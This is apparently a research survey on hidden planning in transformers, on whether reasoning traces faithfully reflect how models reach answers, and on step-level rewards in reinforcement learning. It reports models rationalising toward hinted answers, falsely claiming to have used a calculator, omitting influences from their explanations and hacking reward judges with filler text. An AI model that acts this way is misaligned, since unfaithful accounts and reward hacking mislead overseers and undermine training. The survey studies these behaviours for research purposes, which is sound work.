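A transformer has no loop of this kind within a single token, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, worked out how a small transformer uses its six layers, which have one attention head each. They trained it to write the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a goal at the end of one branch, given the tree's connections, the goal and the root. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

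Take a smaller tree with the connections 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6, 3→7, 5→8 and 5→9. The root is 1 and the goal is 8. To choose between 2 and 3, the network works upward from the goal:

| Layer | What happens | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the two ends of each connection in one hidden state and copies the goal to the last position | 8 |
| 2 | Finds the connection that ends in 8 | 5, 8 |
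| 3 | Finds the connection that ends in 5 | 2, 5, 8 |
| 4 | Finds the connection that ends in 2 | 1, 2, 5, 8 |

The chain has now reached the root, so the first step is 2. A two-layer version would get only as far as 5 and couldn't determine which branch to take. In general, a network with L layers can climb L − 1 connections this way, because the first layer only prepares the information. For six layers, the limit is five.

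The researchers tested whether a head contributes only the node at the relevant height above the goal. They replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that height, which should not hurt performance if the head contributes nothing else. For paths of up to five connections, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

For longer paths, the network uses two other methods. It builds further chains at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them to the main chain where they overlap. Patching those positions had no effect on paths of up to four connections and a large effect on paths of more than five. The last two layers also favour next nodes that have further connections, since a dead end can't lead to the goal, but this is a rule of thumb and doesn't find a route.

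The limit of five applies to a single chain, and parallel computation extends it somewhat. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies another way to get past the limit, in which a one-layer transformer writes the path from goal to root as visible text and then reverses it.

This network learned by next-token prediction, the method that failed on star graphs. The difference in results probably comes from the task. In a tree, the path can branch again after the first step, so copying the next connection isn't enough. Choices close to the goal also need only a short search, which gives training an easy place to start.

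### Block-stacking in language models

Similar evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on Blocksworld, a task in which a model rearranges coloured blocks from one set of stacks into another, one block at a time. The models filled in the colours in plans of up to six steps, and on the hardest level they got 61% and 63% of plans completely right.

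The researchers used 400 correct cases to train and test probes that predict later steps. At the first step, a probe on Llama-2 predicted the block in the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among six colours. Accuracy was higher for nearer steps. But the prompt contains the goal, which restricts what the last step can be, and the test set was small, with only 80 cases.

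Men and colleagues also tested whether earlier steps affect later ones. They hid the colours in all the earlier steps from attention, then revealed one step at a time. Revealing the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They take this as causal proof that the model isn't greedy, meaning that it prepares for more than the next action. That doesn't follow, because even a greedy model has to read its earlier moves to know where the blocks are. The test would need to change the model's representation of the sixth step and leave the visible steps alone.

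*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compresses groups of hidden states into a small set of codes instead of using probes, then measures how much information the codes from before an answer share with the codes from during it. This information extended beyond the next token when the task needed it, but stayed close to the next token where local grammar was enough. The hidden states also kept information about correct continuations that the model didn't write. The paper uses this measure only for comparisons, and the measure doesn't show whether the shared information affects the model's behaviour.

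### How deep a hidden plan can go

The best evidence for a limit in stronger models comes from Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*. They returned to star graphs but asked only for the first node after the start, which leaves no later nodes to copy. They trained each model on a single depth (the number of connections from start to goal), so it couldn't learn easy cases first, and they allowed no written reasoning.

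| Model | Method | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt, reasoning switched off | 7 |

A model counts as reaching a depth if it beats guessing for at least one number of branches, so these figures are generous. GPT-5.4's figure may still be too low, because Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune it.

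The main obstacle here seems to be discovering the method, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had argued, rather than the number of layers, which was the main limit in the tree network. Giving the small transformer more layers didn't help. Large models trained directly on depths of six to eight did no better than guessing, yet some large models trained on shallower graphs could solve problems up to depth eight. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard cases.

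Fine-tuned models are also limited in how well they can carry out the strategy. When they failed on deeper graphs, they often named a node on the correct branch that was too far from the start. This mistake made up 95% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors, and one would expect it from a chain that begins at the goal and stops too early.

Writing the steps out removed the difficulty. Models that learned to write the backward search solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues conclude that models may have to write out complex reasoning, which would make their text more useful for monitoring them. But they also trained the small transformer on written steps and then gradually removed them. It then solved two-branch graphs of depth six perfectly without writing any steps, twice the depth it had reached when trained on answers alone. Training on visible steps can therefore teach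 a model to do the same reasoning without writing it out.

Ordinary questions often allow shortcuts that star graphs don't. A model might remember an answer, guess it from familiar cues or take it from the user's prompt, all without a deep search. So a model can have an answer before it starts to reason, even if its hidden planning is shallow.

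## Reasoning written toward an answer already chosen

In rhymes and articles, the planned word comes at most one line after the hidden state that represents it. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so a model that shaped its trace to reach a chosen answer would be planning backward over far more text. Studies of this possibility often run together three claims that need different evidence:

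- **Early predictability:** hidden states allow someone to predict the final answer before the trace reveals it.
- **Latent commitment:** the answer is also largely fixed, so the text that the model goes on to write seldom changes it.
- **Rationalisation:** the model chooses its reasoning steps because they lead to that answer, whether or not they are true.

A predictable answer can still change, and a model with a fixed answer can still explain accurately what led to it.

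### Working backward from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues compared three arithmetic problems in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One required the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph shows the model finding it from the square root of 64. Another required cos(23423), which the model can't compute directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation. The researchers describe the answer as a guess made without regard for the truth. They add that the graph is incomplete, so the model may have done some work they couldn't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

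The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The solution involved multiplying the cosine by 5. According to the graph, the model divided the user's 4 by that 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine. The true value is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so the step looks plausible even though the model didn't calculate the cosine.

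Intervening on the model gave results consistent with the graph. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the trace consistently ended at the new number. On the square-root problem, the model always found that the root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

This is backward planning in a reasoning step, because the answer that would end the trace determined a number written before it. Maar and colleagues argue that such cases also involve forward planning, because a model must already be considering the suggested answer before it writes an explanation for it. This is less certain, because the 4 was in the prompt and the model could attend to it when needed, much as it can attend to the last word of a line to find a rhyme. Nainani and colleagues' definition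 would put the case under "can't say" for the same reason.

The problem was also artificial, and the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. Their graph doesn't explain why the model used the user's answer at all, because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can look for similar behaviour without examining hidden states. They add a hint that favours one answer, keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and calculate

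disclosure rate = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They biased the prompts, for example by arranging the answers in a positional pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations.

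Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six types of hint: sycophancy (an opinion the model might defer to), consistency, visual patterns, metadata, grader hacking and unethical information. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

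Young gave the same types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates in the earlier study don't hold for reasoning models in general. Consistency hints had the lowest disclosure rate, at 35.5%, followed by sycophancy hints at 53.9%.

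These rates depend partly on how researchers score the traces. Young had previously applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. They also depend on which part of the output researchers score. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases mentioned the hint in the reasoning trace but not in the answer shown after it. Another 32.4% mentioned it in both, and 11.8% in neither. The study detected mentions by keywords, and a trace can mention a professor's opinion without admitting that the opinion decided the answer.

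The wording of a hint also greatly affects how often models acknowledge it. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged the hint in 1% to 3% of cases when it was presented as a leaked answer, and in 17% to 47% when it was presented as someone's suggestion.

None of these experiments shows when a model settled on the hinted answer. It may have adopted the hint immediately, or the hint may have shifted its judgement slightly at each step. A model would have a latent commitment before it started to reason only if it had adopted the hint immediately.

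### Incomplete traces that still affect the answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace omitting the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can include everything that influenced an answer. They ran the hint test on two Llama models and Gemma 3 4B, using questions that take several steps to answer, and at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint.

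Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B. In these cases the answer depended on the trace, even though the trace left out the hint. Even in the setting with the most changes, 40% of the answers stayed the same without the trace.

In another test, researchers made the model unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed when it answered without writing a trace. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the eligible traces contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. The test applies only when the model originally gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it can't show that writing the step was necessary. A changed answer suggests that the step stated something the model relied on, which would also be true of an accurate explanation written after the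 model had decided.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces per question to see how often a model would mention the hint at least once in several attempts. For Gemma and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the probability was close to 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign of incompleteness, but it is weak evidence about any single trace, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would also reach about 90% in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks, so those omissions look more systematic.

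The study's causal analysis also found that traces that don't mention the hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) provides more direct evidence that traces matter. Inserting thoughts into the trace reliably changed the output, but the models rarely mentioned those thoughts when asked about the change. A model can therefore depend on its trace and still give a poor account of what influenced it.

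### Predicting the answer before the first step

In hint experiments, researchers supply the answer that the model may be reasoning towards. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked instead for answers that models had reached by themselves. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and recorded the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the trace. For each layer, they calculated an answer direction, which is the average hidden state before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. They then scored new questions by how closely their hidden states pointed in that direction. The table gives the accuracy of this probe as an AUC, the probability that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation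 gives 1. The ranges cover the five models.

| Yes-or-no task | Probe AUC | Change in accuracy from writing a trace | Answers that changed without the trace | Answers that changed with a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to +12 points | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to +3 points | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
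| Is a statement about sports plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 points | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 points | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers to the anachronism questions with an AUC of 0.999. The model got 88% of the questions right, so the probe must have predicted most of its mistakes too, rather than just detecting the correct answers. But some of the questions are very easy. One describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, so a predictor given only the question might also do well.

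The last two columns help separate predictability from commitment. On anachronisms, the models seldom needed the trace, but inserting a deliberate mistake into it reversed more than half of their answers, so the answer was available early but not fixed. Answers about social behaviour were harder to overturn and come closer to latent commitment. However, GPT-5 created the wrong traces through minimal edits, and a model that already favours the right answer may rarely make such mistakes itself.

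The probes were weakest on the logic questions, where the trace also improved most models' accuracy. Gemma 2 9B got 65% of these questions right without a trace and 90% with one. Much of the computation for these questions apparently happens while the model writes the trace.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a linear probe to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool to handle a request. Before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way through the trace and was nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end in over 80% of cases. The mismatches could be changes of decision or errors by the probe.

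Some of these decisions may be obvious from the prompt. In When2Call, the list of available tools is sometimes empty. The other benchmark, BFCL, combines requests that no available tool fits with simple requests that a tool can handle. A probe could do well on both by detecting whether a suitable tool exists, even if the model has not yet decided anything.

### Cutting the trace short

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through entire traces. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU. At each point, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

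- **Attention probe:** a small predictor reads the hidden states up to that point and learns which positions to weight most.
- **Forced answering:** the researchers end the trace early and have the model choose an option immediately.
- **Text monitor:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and names the option it seems to favour, or none if the text gives no indication.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, but the monitor matched them only later. On one history question, the probe gave option B more than 90% confidence before the trace started. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as though it were still working out the answer.

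On GPQA Diamond, all three predictions improved more gradually. At the start of R1's traces, the probe and forced answering were both wrong in about 40% of cases, whereas two independent random guesses among four options would both be wrong 56% of the time. To compare the datasets, the researchers measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed over the trace. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond, so the gap between easy and hard questions was smaller.

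The gap measures more than pretence. The researchers instructed the monitor not to name an option when in doubt, which delays its predictions. A model that expects the answer to be B may also have good reason to check the other options before saying so.

One of the controls is also weak. The researchers trained a probe on randomly assigned answers, and they take its chance-level accuracy as evidence that the real probe wasn't solving the questions itself. But that probe would have scored at chance either way, because random labels contain nothing that helps with new questions. Forced answering is better evidence because the model produces the answer.

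The attention probe averaged 88% accuracy over R1's traces on MMLU, while a linear probe that read one position at a time reached 32%, close to chance. The chosen option therefore doesn't seem to be stored in the same readable form at every position, and the experiment doesn't identify a planning site like the newline before "rabbit".

Early answers are stable enough that stopping early would save computation. If R1 stopped when the probe reached 95% confidence, it would keep 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and use 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% would also keep 97% of the accuracy and use half the tokens. So even on hard questions, a large part of the trace often adds little to the answer, though rewards for individual steps would still apply to that part.

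### Steering the answer and watching the trace

To test whether an early decision affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues took hidden states from just before the trace and built a steering vector from the difference between those that came before tool calls and those that didn't. They then added or subtracted the vector while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. The table gives the share of 100 decisions that changed at the highest strength tested.

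| Model | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to the direction.

The trace often changed to support the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it again noted that the tool didn't match the request, but decided that the right response was to set the volume to 100. Two language models judged how each trace had changed. On When2Call, they agreed on their judgment in 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, they found that Qwen3-4B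 had invented facts, settings or user intentions in the trace.

Other decisions did not change under steering. GLM-Z1-9B still called the tool in 89 of 100 When2Call cases when the researchers steered it away from doing so. When the same kind of steering failed to change Qwen3-4B's decision, its reasoning traces became 2.3 times as long on average.

Steering also worked better when Qwen3-4B wrote a reasoning trace. At the highest strength, it induced tool calls on When2Call in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with reasoning off. This could mean that the trace helps turn an early tendency into a decision instead of just reporting it. But a longer response also gives the steering more tokens to act on. Steering only the states before the trace would test more directly whether the model had already decided.

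Cox and colleagues' steering experiments have the same limitation, because the researchers added their answer direction at every token after the prompt, including the ones that state the answer. Adding this direction changed answers more often than adding equally large vectors at right angles to it. At high strengths, these other vectors pushed the models towards random guessing. In one example, the steered model justified its answer by claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

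When steering produced a wrong answer, the traces were often too muddled to count as good rationalisations. In a random sample of 200, a language model judged that 47 reached the answer logically from a false premise. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, 108 had both faults, and the judge considered the remaining five sound. Cox and colleagues see the traces with true premises as evidence that the answer need not depend on the written reasoning. They accept that steering might instead have acted directly on the answer tokens, and suggest testing this by stopping the steering before the final answer.

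The same method had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Early probes for this model were also much weaker, except on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models make more of their decisions within the trace. The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the decisions of two reasoning models, and Boppana and colleagues found early answers in the larger GPT-OSS 120B. The task and the steering method probably matter too.

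### Answers that change along the way

On some tasks, a model has little chance to choose its answer before writing out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that models that couldn't find a path through a deep star graph internally could learn to find one by writing out the search. In such cases, much of the computation has to happen in the written steps.

The same question can require more written reasoning from a weaker model. Boppana and colleagues applied their probes to smaller models trained on R1's outputs. On MMLU, the probes' predictions for the 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, while those for the full R1 were accurate almost immediately. This difference also makes it unlikely that the probes computed the answers themselves, since they would then have done equally well on the small model.

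Boppana and colleagues conclude that phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" usually reflect real uncertainty about the answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, R1's probe started with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never fell below that level. These traces still contained 0.020 backtracks, realisations or reconsiderations per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

The timing is less clear. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common shortly after a change in the probe's prediction as at other times. For GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the change. The results also varied with the window size the researchers chose, so they don't establish whether the text reflects a change of answer or helps cause it.

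On a question about Python, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. After R1 had considered each option, the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A model can therefore genuinely change its answer even after a probe has confidently predicted a different one.

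## How rewards for individual reasoning steps are computed

A reasoning trace can contain many steps that no longer affect the answer, as DeepSeek-R1's traces often did on easy questions. Training treats those steps differently depending on whether it scores each step or only the result, and on what the score measures.

### From a sampled trace to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, the model writes several traces for the same question, and a program or another model scores them to decide which should become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model of that name, describes a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model wrote 16 traces per question, and the method compared each trace's reward r with those of its group:

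advantage of trace i = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 traces earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The successful traces then have an advantage of about +1.73 and the failed ones about −0.58. Training changes the weights in the direction

advantage × ∂ log(probability of the trace) / ∂(weights)

Training makes the trace more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two other terms limit how much a single update can change the probabilities and how far the model can drift from an earlier version of itself.

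The log probability of a trace is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a trace gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes good steps in failed traces less likely and false or useless steps in successful traces more likely. If all 16 traces succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *ProcessThinker* (2026) notes that many long traces in a group can get identical rewards this way. Step rewards are meant to give each step its own signal.

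### Three rewards for one solution

Take this problem: a farmer fills 4 boxes with 6 eggs each, breaks 5 eggs and sells the rest for 2 euros each. How much does the farmer earn? The right answer is 38 euros, but a model writes a four-step solution that ends in 36. There are three main ways to reward it:

- **Outcome reward:** 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0.
- **Correctness reward for step t:** a judge's estimate of the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the steps so far.
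- **Progress reward for step t:** V(after step t) − V(before step t), where V is the probability that the solution will end in the correct answer.

Researchers estimate V by having a model continue the partial solution several times and counting how often it gets the right answer. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations from the question alone succeed, and the judge is certain of every verdict.

| Step | Outcome reward | Correctness reward | V after the step | Progress reward |
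|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 4 boxes with 6 eggs each. | | 1 | 6/8 | 0 |
| 2. 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. | | 1 | 7/8 | +1/8 |
| 3. 24 − 5 = 18 eggs are left. | | 0 | 1/8 | −6/8 |
| 4. 18 × 2 = 36, so the answer is 36. | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |

The first step is true but only restates the question, so it earns the full correctness reward but no progress reward. The progress rewards add up to −6/8, which is the outcome (0) minus the chance of success at the start (V = 6/8). The sum equals this difference for any solution, because each intermediate V is added once and subtracted once. If a model's answer is already fixed before the first step, V hardly changes along the trace.

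The correctness reward for step 4 depends on a convention, because the multiplication is right but uses a wrong number. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step. It proposes that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it, and treats everything after an incorrect step as incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses only the position of the first error as the label, because the correctness of later steps can be ambiguous.

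A model trained to score steps is called a process reward model, but papers differ on what the score estimates. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it as the correctness of a step, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the probability of reaching the correct answer, which is V. In the example, the first step would score 1 under the first definition and 6/8 under the second.

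### The first comparison with outcome feedback

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school maths problems of GSM8K. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions written by the model. The researchers trained one scoring model on these labels and another to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right.

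The experiments used expert iteration, a simpler form of reinforcement learning than GRPO, in which the model generates many candidates and learns to imitate the best. In the runs with the step-trained scorer, the model generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The table also includes runs without any reinforcement learning. "Flawed traces" is the share of problems with a correct final answer where the reasoning had at least one wrong step.

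| Starting point | Signal in reinforcement learning | Method of choosing the answer | Flawed traces | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples in the prompt | Final answer | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Training on human-written solutions | None | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on human-written solutions | None | Step-trained scorer | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Training on human-written solutions | Step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 3.8% | 12.9% |
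| Training on human-written solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as imitating human solutions, but more of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. This is the study's main argument for feedback on the process. It is not evidence that step labels train a better scorer than outcome labels, since the last two rows are almost the same. The annotators also disagreed so often that the 3.8% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1%.

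The outcome-trained scorer did well partly because its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcomes it was trained to predict. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and suggested it may be specific to GSM8K.

### Using step scores only to choose an answer

The best-known result in favour of step labels comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), for which people labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. To make the labels more informative, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that their current scorer rated highly despite a wrong answer.

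"Let's Verify Step by Step" fine-tuned GPT-4's base model to predict human labels of whether each step in a solution was correct. It then scored each solution by multiplying its steps' predicted probabilities of being correct. For each of 500 test problems, it sampled up to 1,860 solutions and kept the highest-scoring one. This solved 78.2% of the problems, more than majority voting or a scorer trained on outcomes. On recent science and maths exam questions, with 100 samples each, choosing solutions by their step scores solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for outcome scores and 61.3% for majority voting.

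The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, which their large step scorer labelled in place of humans. The scorer trained on step labels again did better. But they deliberately did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so they tested only how well step scores select among finished answers.

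Using the judge to select among sampled solutions doesn't change the model that writes them. If the judge overrates some kind of bad reasoning, the mistake matters only when that reasoning appears in the samples. In training, the same mistake rewards the bad reasoning, so the next round of samples will contain more of it. A judge that selects well may therefore still be a poor source of rewards.

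### Labels without human annotators

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with labels computed from sampled continuations. A 7-billion-parameter model completed each partial solution eight times. The label could be either the share of completions that reached the right answer, which estimates V, or 1 if any completion reached it and 0 otherwise. The researchers used the second because it was easier to train on.

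In the egg problem, step 3 would then count as good, because one of the eight continuations corrected the mistake and reached the right answer. Labels can be wrong because the model repairs a wrong step or can't finish the problem after a correct one. Wang and colleagues accept that the labels are noisy but found them good enough to train a useful scorer.

Math-Shepherd tested its step scorer separately for choosing solutions and for training a model. When the scorer chose among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B to each MATH problem, its choice was correct for 47.0% of problems, compared with 45.3% for a scorer trained on outcomes. In the training test, Mistral-7B received a reward at the end of every step, and its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with outcome scores instead raised accuracy to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH, so most of the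 improvement didn't require step rewards.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that gains from automatic step rewards had been small because the rewards measured the wrong thing. A model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find an answer, so they reward the change in V. Rewarding V itself can fail badly. In the egg problem, it would give a reward of 6/8 for restating the question, and again for each further restatement. When the researchers trained a model on V as estimated with a strong solver, it learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

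The progress reward's effect also depends on which model's V it measures. If the model being trained writes the continuations, the progress reward adds nothing new on average, because the outcome reward already favours a step to the extent that the step raises that model's chance of success. Step-level estimates can still make the signal less noisy, which is the benefit the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises.

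Setlur and colleagues therefore estimate progress with a second model, the prover, and combine it with the outcome:

reward for a step = V(after the step, for the model in training) + α × progress(for the prover)

where α sets the weight of the second term. A very weak prover fails whatever the step, and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so both report almost no progress. One way to get a useful prover is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any of them works, which turns a success probability p into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, the progress is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.42 with four and only 0.03 with 32. In their experiments on selection, four attempts usually worked best.

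The training experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Training with progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over training with outcome rewards alone, and matched the outcome-only result with about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both sizes, although the models in training soon surpassed it. This is the strongest early result for step rewards in training, but it covers one family of small models and one set of maths problems.

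### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without them

These results date from 2022 to 2024. For problems with checkable answers, a simpler method largely replaced this approach. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of R1, learned from only two rewards, one for a correct answer or code that passed its tests, and one for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The final R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, the set Lightman and colleagues used, without choosing among many samples.

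*DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the model being trained finds outputs that score highly without being good. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also have required more computing power and complicated the process.

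*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds two difficulties from the R1 report's description of failed early attempts. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. These difficulties come from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and they apply more to learned judges than to step rewards in general.

R1's reasoning also received some direct rewards. To stop the model from mixing languages, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, though this reward slightly reduced performance. In the last stage of training, a safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary.

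*Stop Summation* (2025) describes three ways models hacked step rewards. When training added up the rewards of all steps, the model wrote more and more "thinking" steps and fewer that attempted a solution. With a different baseline, it learned to put everything into one enormous step. It also wrote meaningless text instead of a solution, which the judge rated highly because it scored each step without taking into account that nothing useful would follow.

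Summing the step scores is part of the problem, because ten harmless filler steps that each score 0.9 add 9 to the total. The paper proposes using the lowest step score instead, which filler can't raise. It also recommends adding a reward for verified final answers, but a run with verified answers and doubled step rewards still collapsed after 365 updates.

### Step rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to develop step rewards, often by changing what scores the steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models generalise poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

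Some newer judges are therefore reasoning models themselves. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains a judge that writes an analysis of each step before calling it correct or incorrect. To create training examples without known answers, a model writes such an analysis, critiques it, and merges the two into one improved text. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes RL Tango, which trains this kind of judge through reinforcement learning using only the correctness of final answers. A judge that reasons can detect errors that a judge giving only a score would miss, but it is still a learned model that the model being trained can exploit.

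Other methods avoid a learned judge or train it on more reliable labels. *ProcessThinker* adds step rewards to GRPO by sampling continuations during training, without a separate reward model. *LeanPRM* trains a judge of ordinary mathematical prose on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned step judge brings back the opportunities for reward hacking that checkable answers had removed. It instead uses programs to check whether each operation meets its declared specification, so the method is limited to steps that a program can check.

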